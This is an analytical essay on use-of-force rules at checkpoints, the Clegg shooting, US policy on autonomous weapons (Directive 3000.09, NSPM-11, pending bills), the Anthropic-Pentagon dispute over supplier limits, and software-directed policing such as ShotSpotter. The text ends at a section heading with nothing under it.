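Armies turn the law on force into short orders that a soldier can apply at a barrier. American forces have two sets, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued together in 2005. The standing rules of engagement mainly cover operations abroad. Under them, a senior authority can declare an enemy force hostile, after which troops may attack its members on sight. Against anyone else, troops may defend themselves from an attack or from hostile intent, which they judge from behaviour that suggests the person is about to attack. An "imminent" threat need not be immediate under these rules, so the decision to use force depends heavily on this judgement.

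US forces follow stricter orders, called the standing rules for the use of force, in security and support tasks at home. These rules allow deadly force only when lesser means have failed or would clearly be useless, and mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They make exceptions for some property, including assets the government considers vital to national security. The general who commanded the troops sent to Los Angeles in 2025 testified that his second priority, after their welfare, was that they follow these rules "exactly as was written", according to The Cipher Brief's *A Test of Limits*. The troops' training slides also listed police tasks they were not to perform.

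British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried their orders on using force on a card known as the Yellow Card. Andrew Robathan, an MP and former soldier, read long extracts from it in parliament (Hansard, 1995). The card told soldiers to use the minimum force necessary and to fire only as a last resort, after a challenge if possible. They could open fire on someone who was committing an act likely to endanger life, or was about to, if there was "no other way to prevent the danger". They could fire only aimed shots, and no more than necessary. They could also shoot at a person who was deliberately driving at someone, if nothing else would stop the driver.

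These orders changed often, like the American rules of the 1990s. The Irish Times' *`Yellow Card' revised six times between 1969 and 1972* reports that the Cabinet approved the instructions, which suggests that ministers saw the wording as a political matter as well as a tactical one. Hansard (1984) records a defence minister telling Parliament that the armed forces had exchanged fire in 73 incidents in 1984 and had fired first in 24. In roughly a third of cases, then, soldiers had to judge what somebody was "about to" do before he did it, and the figures do not show how often they were right.

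### Half a second in Belfast

In September 1990 a stolen car with its headlights full on accelerated towards a patrol of British paratroopers in west Belfast, after soldiers had shouted at the driver to stop. Private Lee Clegg fired four shots. According to *Shooting of joyrider by soldier was murder* (Magrath, 1995), a law report on *R v Clegg*, the trial judge accepted that Clegg fired the first three to defend himself or a comrade. The judge found that Clegg fired the fourth after the car had passed, when it no longer endangered anyone, and that this bullet killed Karen Reilly, a passenger in the back seat. Julian Brazier, an MP who defended Clegg in a 1995 debate, put the gap between the third and fourth shots at about half a second.

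The judge convicted Clegg of murder, and in January 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the verdict. The law then treated self-defence as all or nothing, so a soldier who used too much force could not have the charge reduced to manslaughter. The Lords also observed that Clegg had "no scope for graduated force", because he could only fire a high-velocity rifle or do nothing. Under the UN principles, governments should avoid this predicament by giving officers a range of weapons and protective equipment.

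A court later quashed Clegg's murder conviction. The University of Exeter's *Lee Clegg*, an entry in a database of miscarriages of justice, reports new evidence suggesting that the fourth bullet had entered the side of the car. The Independent explained that this mattered because the trial court had treated shots at the front or side as lawful. A retrial cleared Clegg of murder, and a later appeal overturned his one remaining conviction because of doubt about when he had fired. These rulings did not overturn the principle that permission to shoot ends when the danger does.

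Other soldiers on the patrol had made the facts harder to establish. One stamped on a colleague's leg to make it look as if the car had hit him. Video and a gun that recorded the time and direction of every shot might have settled within a day questions that the courts argued over for years. This is an inference, and it assumes that the army keeps the recording and hands it over.

### A car that does not stop

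Suppose a car drives towards the hypothetical checkpoint at 54 kilometres an hour, or 15 metres a second, and the guards notice it 90 metres from the painted line. If it keeps that speed, it will reach the line in six seconds. Before anyone fires, somebody needs to know which rules on force apply.

| Time | Distance | What somebody must know |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before the line | 90 m | Can the driver see the line, the lights and the soldiers? |
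| 5 seconds | 75 m | Has he noticed the order to stop, and does he understand it? |
| 4 seconds | 60 m | Is he braking? Who else is in the car? |
| 3 seconds | 45 m | Would a barrier or spikes stop the car? Can people get out of its way? |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | Is there any sign of an attack besides the failure to stop? |
| 1 second | 15 m | Is the car heading for someone? Would a shot end the danger, and who is in the line of fire? |
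| At the line | 0 m | Is anyone still in its path? |
| 1 second after | 15 m beyond | Does the car still threaten anybody's life? |

Under conduct-of-hostilities rules, the driver's identity matters most. If the unit has reliable information that he is an enemy fighter, it may shoot at 90 metres or after he has passed and is driving away, but it must still consider the risk to the passengers and the market behind the line. If nobody knows who he is, the soldiers must presume he is a civilian. He loses civilian protection if he takes a direct part in the fighting, for instance by driving a bomb at them. Ignoring a stop sign is not taking part in the fighting, though a frightened soldier may see it as the start of an attack.

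Under law-enforcement rules, guards can shoot a driver, even a known fighter, only if he poses a grave danger to life and nothing milder will work. They must warn him first if there is time. Once the car has passed, they usually can't shoot, although they might still be allowed to if he were now heading for a crowd at speed, or if they had solid grounds to think the car held a bomb.

The two bodies of law differ most on a known fighter who is driving away. Their rules for an unknown driver are quite similar, which may be why armies that disagree about the law behave alike at checkpoints. Dörmann writes that some states are reluctant to accept that law-enforcement rules legally apply in war, yet increasingly use "escalation of force" procedures there. Soldiers begin with signs and signals, then give warnings, and shoot only if those fail.

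At the speed in the table, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 39 metres to stop. If he first understands the order 30 metres from the line, he will cross it whatever he intends. His failure to stop is then almost no evidence of his intent, but it is exactly what a simple target profile would detect.

Brazier told Parliament about a case of this kind from his own family. His father was a 20-year-old officer escorting a convoy near Haifa in 1947. An armoured civilian vehicle stopped when his men ordered it to, then raced away from a gun battle. He tried to fire an anti-tank weapon at it, but the weapon misfired. The vehicle was full of women and children. Brazier used the story to argue, fairly, that tragedies can happen without anyone being to blame. It is also good evidence that people flee checkpoints because they are afraid.

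The cheapest improvement is to gain time by slowing cars down. Concrete blocks that make every car weave through at 18 kilometres an hour would lengthen the six seconds to eighteen and shorten the stopping distance to about 9 metres. An army that had the blocks but did not use them would struggle to argue, under *McCann*, that it had planned to avoid killing.

### Is autonomous force harder to justify in policing?

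Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2016 that police have a duty to protect the public and that the rules on police force call for more personal human judgement than the rules of war do. In war, some targets, such as warships and radars, are lawful because of what they are, and a machine might recognise them from a profile. Police can't lawfully target someone because of the category he belongs to, so an officer has to decide whether this person threatens a life at this moment and whether anything short of shooting would work. Heyns also thought that killing by machine violated human dignity. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

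The best reply is that soldiers and police officers sometimes shoot too early because they may die if they wait, while a machine has no life to lose. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made this argument about war, where he thinks robots could risk holding their fire when they are unsure of a target. The argument seems, if anything, stronger in policing, where the law allows force only as a last resort. A mounted gun could wait until the car had hit the barrier, and could stop firing as soon as the car had passed. If such guns killed fewer people by mistake than frightened young soldiers and police officers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths.

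This is a serious reply, but a remotely operated weapon provides most of the same benefit, since its operator is not in danger either. Waiting is also less attractive when the car is heading for a child at the market rather than for the gun. Fewer mistakes would not resolve Heyns's objection about dignity, which would apply even to a machine that was never wrong. His objection is strongest where a machine would start the shooting, while the reply works best for software that only prevents shooting, for example by locking the trigger once a car has gone by.

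### Do strict rules put soldiers at risk?

Some politicians think the rules are already too tight for human soldiers. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, favours "maximum lethality" and has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In a 2024 interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, he said that when he served in Iraq in 2005, a military lawyer told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket-propelled grenade unless he was pointing it at them. Hegseth said he took his men aside afterwards and told them to engage an enemy before the enemy could aim.

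If the lawyer said this, the rule was stricter than the law of war, which lets soldiers shoot an enemy fighter whether or not he is aiming. Commanders may choose such a rule because they can't reliably tell fighters from armed residents, or because each wrongful killing makes enemies. But a soldier who waits may be hit. Hegseth's remedy was also a problem, because a platoon leader replaced an order he disliked with his own. He had to tell his soldiers about the change, whereas somebody with access to an automated gun's settings could make the same change without telling anybody.

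The Hansard debate on Clegg sets out the case for looser rules in more detail. Robathan said that soldiers worried so much about the rules that they would not fire, and that such soldiers were no use in Northern Ireland. Brazier said that a soldier who shot a man just before he threw a bomb was within the rules, but one who shot him just afterwards might be a criminal. Cars were also a real danger. Earlier in the same tour, a driver had scooped up a soldier from Clegg's company on his bonnet and crushed him to death. Brazier suggested that a soldier who reasonably believed he was following the Yellow Card should have a complete defence in court, which implies that the card did not already provide one.

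Joe Hendron, the MP for west Belfast, replied that joyriders were out on those roads every night. In 25 years, he said, nobody had linked a speeding joyrider's car to paramilitaries. Robathan answered that a soldier can't easily tell a joyrider from a terrorist, and described a 1976 shooting in which the gunmen used a stolen car. Both men may have been right. If so, a rule that let soldiers fire at every car that sped past would occasionally have stopped a gunman and much more often have killed teenagers.

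Neither side produced figures on how many soldiers had died because they hesitated. MPs compared the roughly 300 people killed by the security forces with the 648 members of those forces killed by terrorists, but those totals include bombings and ambushes that no rule on opening fire would have prevented. It is plausible that strict rules endanger troops. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who served under such rules, which deserves some weight. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that a sole focus on lethality is "inherently incompatible with civilian protection". This is hard to dispute as a statement about priorities, but it doesn't show how strict a particular rule should be.

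The argument from soldiers' safety also depends on where the soldiers are. At a barrier in Belfast, a soldier stood a few feet from the traffic. If an operator two streets away controls the gun guarding the line, a speeding car may threaten only the gun and its mast, and the law-enforcement rules do not allow anyone to kill a driver to protect them.

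## Who is in command when a machine can fire?

A soldier guarding a barrier takes orders from the officers above him. If an automated gun guards it instead, whether the gun fires depends on five decisions by people who may never have met.

| Decision | Who normally makes it | Where automation can move it |
|---|---|---|
| To deploy | Political leaders and senior commanders | Mostly stays with them, though officials who approve types of weapon gain a say |
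| To set the rules | Senior commanders, with legal advice | To engineers who turn orders into target profiles and thresholds |
| To activate | The commander on the spot, then each soldier who chooses to fire | To whoever switches on the automatic mode |
| To stop | Any superior, or the soldier himself | To a supervisor with a working link, or a supplier who can shut the system down |
| To change the software | No equivalent: commanders brief and retrain soldiers | To engineers and suppliers |

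The last column is mostly inference from how such machines work, rather than a record of things that have gone wrong.

The decision to deploy changes least, though people may still dispute it, as American presidents and state governors have. It is easier to lose track of who sets the rules. At the hypothetical checkpoint, the captain tells his soldiers to challenge anyone who approaches quickly, and they know roughly what he means. The software needs a number for "quickly", so last year an engineer at the manufacturer chose three metres per second. The captain accepted the gun but has never seen that number, which is a jogging pace and slower than children run when they are late for school.

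The American military also expects the decision to activate to shift from people to machines. In April 2026 it approved guidance on choosing targets in battle that describes a future in which "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replace systems in which a person initiates them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished document, says the guidance also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, because the passage describes future systems and the official was talking about current ones. If the change comes, commanders will make fewer decisions about individual attacks, and supervisors will have to catch more mistakes.

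Human guards have no close equivalent to a software update, which can put the gun's behavior at odds with the captain's written orders. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 holds developers accountable for code that AI tools write and requires a person to review any AI-made change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule is sensible, but the reviewer will usually be another engineer, so someone would still need to tell the captain about the change.

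### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these decisions is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds the armed forces but not the police or the border agency, and it does not cover mines or unarmed machines.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way and includes supervised weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, rank and track people and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses whom to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A gun set to fire at "anyone who crosses the line" therefore counts as autonomous under the directive, as it does under the Geneva experts' description.

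The directive's best-known requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says the level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment here means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. So a captain who studies the street, picks the hours and switches on the gun might satisfy the requirement without ever seeing the person it shoots. Officials would decide whether that level of judgment is appropriate outside a school.

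Some of those officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive itself defines weapons that need no such operator and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have meant that the military has never used such a weapon without an operator in the loop, but outsiders would struggle to check that. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment when asked about reviews of specific weapons.

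The testing requirements are more concrete. Developers have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and try to fool it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for input. Operators need clear controls for switching functions on and off. Engineers must check that any changes made after the first round of operational tests have not weakened critical safety features.

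The aim is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The drafters added that this does not mean minimizing the risk by never engaging targets. An army at war could hardly accept any other standard. But at a guard post in a town, law-enforcement rules make shooting a last resort, so the law might require a gun that almost never fires.

Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons are used. Each review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and either the under secretary responsible for research, at the first review, or the one responsible for acquisition, at the second. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

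### Which perimeter guns need senior review?

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. One exemption covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend "installations with personnel", but only when they select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, to intercept sudden or massed attacks. A gun that selects human targets by itself therefore does not qualify for this exemption, even under close human supervision.

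| Gun at the perimeter of a US base | Is senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every target, and the gun has no automatic mode | No, even if the targets are people |
| The same gun, with an automatic mode for use against people that normally stays off | Yes |
| A supervised automatic gun for incoming rockets and drones | No |
| A supervised automatic gun for use against people | Yes |
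| A supervised automatic gun for use against approaching vehicles | Unclear |

The C-RAM guns in Baghdad appear to belong in the third row. If the American army owned remotely operated towers like those on the Gaza fence, they would fall in the first row, provided they have no automatic mode. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, but no senior official has to consider whether a machine gun should be placed above a market.

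The exemption is hard to apply to vehicles because it does not mention people inside the equipment. A lorry full of explosives is plausibly "materiel", a term the directive takes from the department's dictionary, and a car bomb is certainly a sudden attack. But a gun that stops car bombs by firing at any car that fails to slow down will also fire at confused drivers and their passengers. A careful official would send such a gun for review, but a hurried one could argue that it was exempt because its targets were only cars.

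The directive also addresses mission drift by requiring a new review if a weapon's algorithms, tasks, surroundings or targets come to "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Moving an autonomous gun from an empty border to a town would surely qualify, and a major software update might too. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. These rules are a better safeguard against mission drift than most human deployments have had. But the service that wants a change is usually the first to judge whether it is substantial, and a working group of officials advises only on request.

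The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the department to report these waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. Legislators may therefore know much more about these weapons than people who live beside a base.

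### Rewriting the directive in ninety days

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. His order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broad instruction to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, but one may exist, since the Pentagon did not publish its April guidance on targeting either. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

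The memorandum gives only general hints about what the new text should contain. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes software. It also calls for systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A gun that fires by itself while a supervisor watches could meet that definition, even if the supervisor could take corrective action only after someone had been shot.

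The administration argues for speed on the grounds that delay can also kill people. According to the memorandum, America's competitors are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, while earlier administrations held back American troops with "undue bureaucracy". It also says that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise, an argument the US government had already made in a 2018 paper. Hegseth said on 30 September that war was changing faster than the process meant to support it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

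That figure is a good reason to buy cheap drones quickly, but it is much weaker evidence for removing human decisions, because drones also let people carry out strikes from a distance. Speed matters most against rockets. At a road barrier, concrete blocks give people more time to respond than faster software does.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to restrict American bases or flights. He asked six questions, including what protects host-nation civilians and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has any staff who work on civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June. About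 a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had not yet received a reply.

Gallego objected before anyone had written the new text, so he could not show that it would weaken anything. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He has a point, since soldiers have to stand next to them. But to soldiers, reliability mainly means that the gun stops attackers and spares their own side. Residents also need it not to harm them, and they have no say in what gets built.

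### What ten project officials told the auditors

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), offers some evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. Its report of 14 October 2026 draws on a survey of ten officials, each involved in one AI project, out of more than 300 such projects at the Pentagon. The tools identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions, among other tasks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a copy of an NPR story, gives the main results:

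- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the tool in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tool after deployment.

A team that looks for risks should find some, so the first result is not bad news. The third is more worrying, even in so small a sample, because a perimeter changes with the seasons, traffic and neighbours, and somebody has to notice when the software no longer suits it.

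Ten officials cannot represent 300 projects, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage and clarify who oversees this work, but it had done neither by 22 October.

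### What Congress might put into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Directive 3000.09 into its draft of the 2027 defence act. If enacted, those rules could be undone only by another act of Congress, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it does not explain what human judgment involves.

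Parts of that text come from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat (Kelly, 2026). The bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Testers would have to repeat their work after a significant software update or a change of surroundings. The military would also log cases in which a system picked the wrong target but nobody fired. At a checkpoint, where most errors would probably be false alarms, the military could use that log to find a bad setting before anyone was killed.

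Two of the bill's provisions are vague. Operators must be able to intervene "when appropriate given system design", so a designer could argue that his design made intervention inappropriate. The closing clause protects supervised weapons that intercept "incoming threats" but omits the directive's limit to materiel, so a man running at a gate might count as an incoming threat. Congress would do well to copy the directive's clearer wording on this point.

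The House text leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House had passed its bill 216 to 212, the Senate had stalled, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the committee would have to start again. Jack Reed, whose own bill shaped the Senate text, is in line to chair it.

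### A new command and many offices

In his September speech, Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation in law. Greenberg Traurig argues in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create it under existing powers, though the Senate must confirm its commander and Congress may have to grant some of its budget and buying powers.

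Despite its name, the command might not give the order to fire. Its stated mission is mostly to build and supply uncrewed systems, and the Senate draft would have a similar command operate through existing commands. The new command's planners want regional commanders to choose their own mix of machines, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The new commander could still strongly influence which guns exist and how soldiers train with them.

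Other offices would still share in the decision. Before a unit can use a counter-drone system, separate groups of officials must approve its network connections, radio frequencies, safety and legality, and any of them can delay it. In September Hegseth ordered them to move faster, with legal reviews in ten days and interim approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which makes refusals easier to trace and probably makes officials more inclined to approve requests. The department said that the memo did not change the rules on using the systems.

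### Can a supplier set limits?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence work.

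Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough to operate weapons and that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance. It did not object to all military work, and NOTUS relays reports that Claude helped to organise American strikes on Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the military might come to depend on a model whose supplier then blocked its use in an emergency.

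Michael's worry is reasonable. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, and a base under attack should not have to check a supplier's terms of service. NSPM-11 later adopted this view, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. But a limit both sides agree to in a contract before deployment is different from a hidden off switch, and the Pentagon can buy from another company.

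"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no US law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that restrains them. A supplier may know better than a general where its model fails, but it also has a reputation to protect and can change its terms when business requires. Clear limits in a statute would be better than relying on the Pentagon or a supplier.

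By late October Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Companies usually ask for this after losing before a smaller panel of judges. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not have to accept its terms, because the case concerns the designation rather than the contract.

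## What changes when software directs soldiers or police?

A lot of military and police software sends armed people to places and gives them reasons to suspect whoever they find there, but doesn't fire weapons itself. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it mostly doesn't apply to this software.

### From a loud noise to a patrol

At 9.40 one evening, a microphone on the market roof near the hypothetical checkpoint picks up two bangs.

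1. Alert. Software compares the sound with stored recordings and gives it a 70 per cent chance of being gunfire.
2. Ranking. A second program puts the alert at the top of the supervisor's list, because the same alley produced four alerts last month. Nobody found anything on those four occasions, but the program counts only alerts.
3. Approval. The program proposes sending the nearest patrol, and the supervisor clicks "approve".
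4. Dispatch. Four soldiers' phones show the words "Shots fired, alley behind school" and a picture of the last person the camera recorded there, a man in a heavy coat.
5. Encounter. The soldiers run into a dark alley with their rifles up. The man puts his hand in his pocket to turn off his music.

The bangs that the software detected came from a trader closing a metal shutter. The soldiers still decide whether to shoot, and the rules on force apply to them in full. But their alert reads "shots fired", although the software estimated only a 70 per cent chance of gunfire, and it labels a passer-by a suspect before any of them has seen him.

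The supervisor is supposed to catch this before she approves an alert. Suppose she receives 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check, which means watching the video and telephoning someone nearby, takes six minutes. Checking them all would take twelve hours, so she has to approve or reject at least 40 without a proper check. If her superiors make her explain every rejection in writing, and would blame her for a missed gunman but never for a wasted patrol, she will probably approve nearly all of those.

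An army can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a supervisor is checking the software's alerts, because she should approve almost all of them if the software is good. It could add some known false alerts to her list and count how many she rejects.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a system that directs officers to suspected gunfire. Microphones on city streets pick up loud noises, and software and human "acoustic experts" decide which ones were gunshots (EFF, 2021). The police then send officers. The city's inspector general reviewed 50,176 alerts from 1 January 2020 to 31 May 2021, or about 97 a day. Officers found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 per cent of them, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. Only 1,056 alerts, about 2 per cent, appeared to have led directly to an investigatory stop, a brief detention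 for questioning.

Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reports the company's reply that its system is 97 per cent accurate. Both figures could be right, since people who fire guns often leave before the police arrive and may leave no evidence. If the company is right, only about 1,500 of the alerts were false. But officers found no evidence of a gun crime after roughly 45,600 alerts, and it is hard to see how anyone could know what caused most of those noises. PBS quotes the inspector general's complaint that the police department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis" of whether the technology worked.

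The 9.1 per cent matters more to people in the street when officers arrive. Even after a real gunshot, the person who fired may be gone, and the officers meet whoever is left. In spring 2021 an officer answering an alert chased and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. Fox News reports that, according to police, Toledo had been holding a gun that another man had fired minutes earlier. Body-camera video appeared to show that his hands were empty when the officer shot him. The alert was correct, so a more accurate microphone would not have prevented his death.

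The alerts also affected people unconnected to any particular alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) says that the technology changed police behaviour and that some officers perceived and treated people differently in areas with frequent alerts. The count of 1,056 stops would miss much of this, because an officer who stops a man for being in a "ShotSpotter area" isn't responding to a specific alert. EFF reads the finding as evidence that police used the system to justify illegal searches. This claim goes further than the inspector general's wording, but the worry is reasonable, since a neighbourhood's alert count includes every noise that officers never explained.

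The inspector general argued that a department which sends officers "into potentially dangerous situations with little information" should be able to show the benefit, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*, but did not claim that ShotSpotter was useless. Chicago stopped using it in September 2024, but the mayor had campaigned against it, so his decision adds little to the evidence about its accuracy.

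### Minotaurs instead of centaurs

Officers in Chicago still chose what to do once they arrived. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect software to make more of these decisions. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, had compared future military teams to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will look more like minotaurs, which have a bull's head and a man's body. In these teams, software would set the goals and pick the targets, and people would lift, drive and shoot.

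Software has improved faster at mental work than robots have at physical work. A computer can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to rank targets, but a robot struggles to clear a building or carry shells through mud. Much of an officer's job is therefore easier to automate than a private's. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. Software assigns goods to whichever shelves save time, so workers can't find anything without a handheld device that directs them.

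Sparrow and Henschke then argue that war will push armies in the same direction, because a side that lets software allocate targets can act faster. They say soldiers will also learn to trust software that is usually right and draws on more sensors than they can. Once the software is good enough, a soldier who overrides it may endanger his comrades. Its advice will then acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", even though no one decided to put a machine in charge.

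Sparrow and Henschke suspect that software already directs the operators of C-RAM, the gun that defends Baghdad. Scharre counts C-RAM as a centaur because US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke reply that an operator who is unlikely to contradict the machine is not really in charge of it. They give no figures on how often C-RAM operators refuse authorisation, so this remains a suspicion, but it is plausible because an incoming shell leaves so little time to decide.

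Scharre argues that people should lead the team mainly because software handles unexpected situations and moral judgements badly. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the setting often makes the judgement easy. In a particular battle, for example, every enemy tank or submarine may be a lawful target. This answer works fairly well for a naval battle but poorly for a market, where most of the people in view are shoppers and a person's shape doesn't make them a lawful target.

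Sparrow and Henschke also consider whether it is wrong in itself for machines to send people to their deaths. One objection is that a machine can't show the respect required by Kant's principle that people must never be used merely as tools. Another comes from a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. On this view, a machine's power over soldiers is arbitrary because it can't take part in giving and weighing reasons. Sparrow and Henschke think both objections have merit, but point out that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still feel that something is wrong with machines sending people to their deaths, and add that anyone who thinks machines may not give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines may kill them.

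The reply about enlistment is fairly persuasive for soldiers, but it doesn't apply to the man in the alley, who is also subject to the software's choices and never enlisted. Policing also weakens the military argument for minotaurs, which depends on the need to beat a faster enemy. A patrol that arrives two minutes later but knows that the noise was a shutter has done a better job than one that arrives sooner without knowing.

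### Is an instruction from software an order?

Software can't legally hold command or be tried for neglecting the duties that come with it. Command authority belongs to a person appointed by the state. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to be under a command that is responsible for its subordinates' conduct, and it obliges commanders to prevent and punish violations. A court can try a commander who fails to do so.

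A message on a soldier's phone is therefore either advice or an order from a person, delivered by software. If the captain has told the patrol to go wherever the system sends it, the soldiers must go, because they are obeying the captain. If he has told them only to take the alerts into account, the sergeant may decide to stay put, though he should be ready to explain that decision if the shots were real. The message could look the same on the screen in both cases. An army could easily fix this by putting the responsible officer's name on every order and marking everything else "unconfirmed".

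Soldiers must refuse orders that are clearly criminal. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can cite an order as a defence only if he had a legal duty to obey it, did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The UN's principles on police use of force reject this defence if an officer knew that an order to use lethal force was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable chance to refuse. They also forbid governments to punish officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force.

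These rules work well when a soldier can tell from the order itself that it is unlawful. An order to shoot everyone in an alley is plainly criminal, whether a person or software sends it. But an order to go and stop an armed man in the alley is lawful even if there is no armed man, and a soldier can't refuse it merely because software produced it. When he gets there, he has to look for himself and decide whether the person he finds threatens a life now.

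A soldier who follows software's instruction without looking for himself may be in a worse legal position than one who obeyed a human. The Rome Statute's limited defence covers orders from a government or a superior, and a program is neither. A soldier who shot because a red box appeared on his screen would have to argue that he made an honest mistake, unless he could show that a superior had told him to rely on the box. This is an inference from the treaty's wording, and it gives soldiers a selfish reason to ask who is behind an instruction.

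### Lavender and the Gospel

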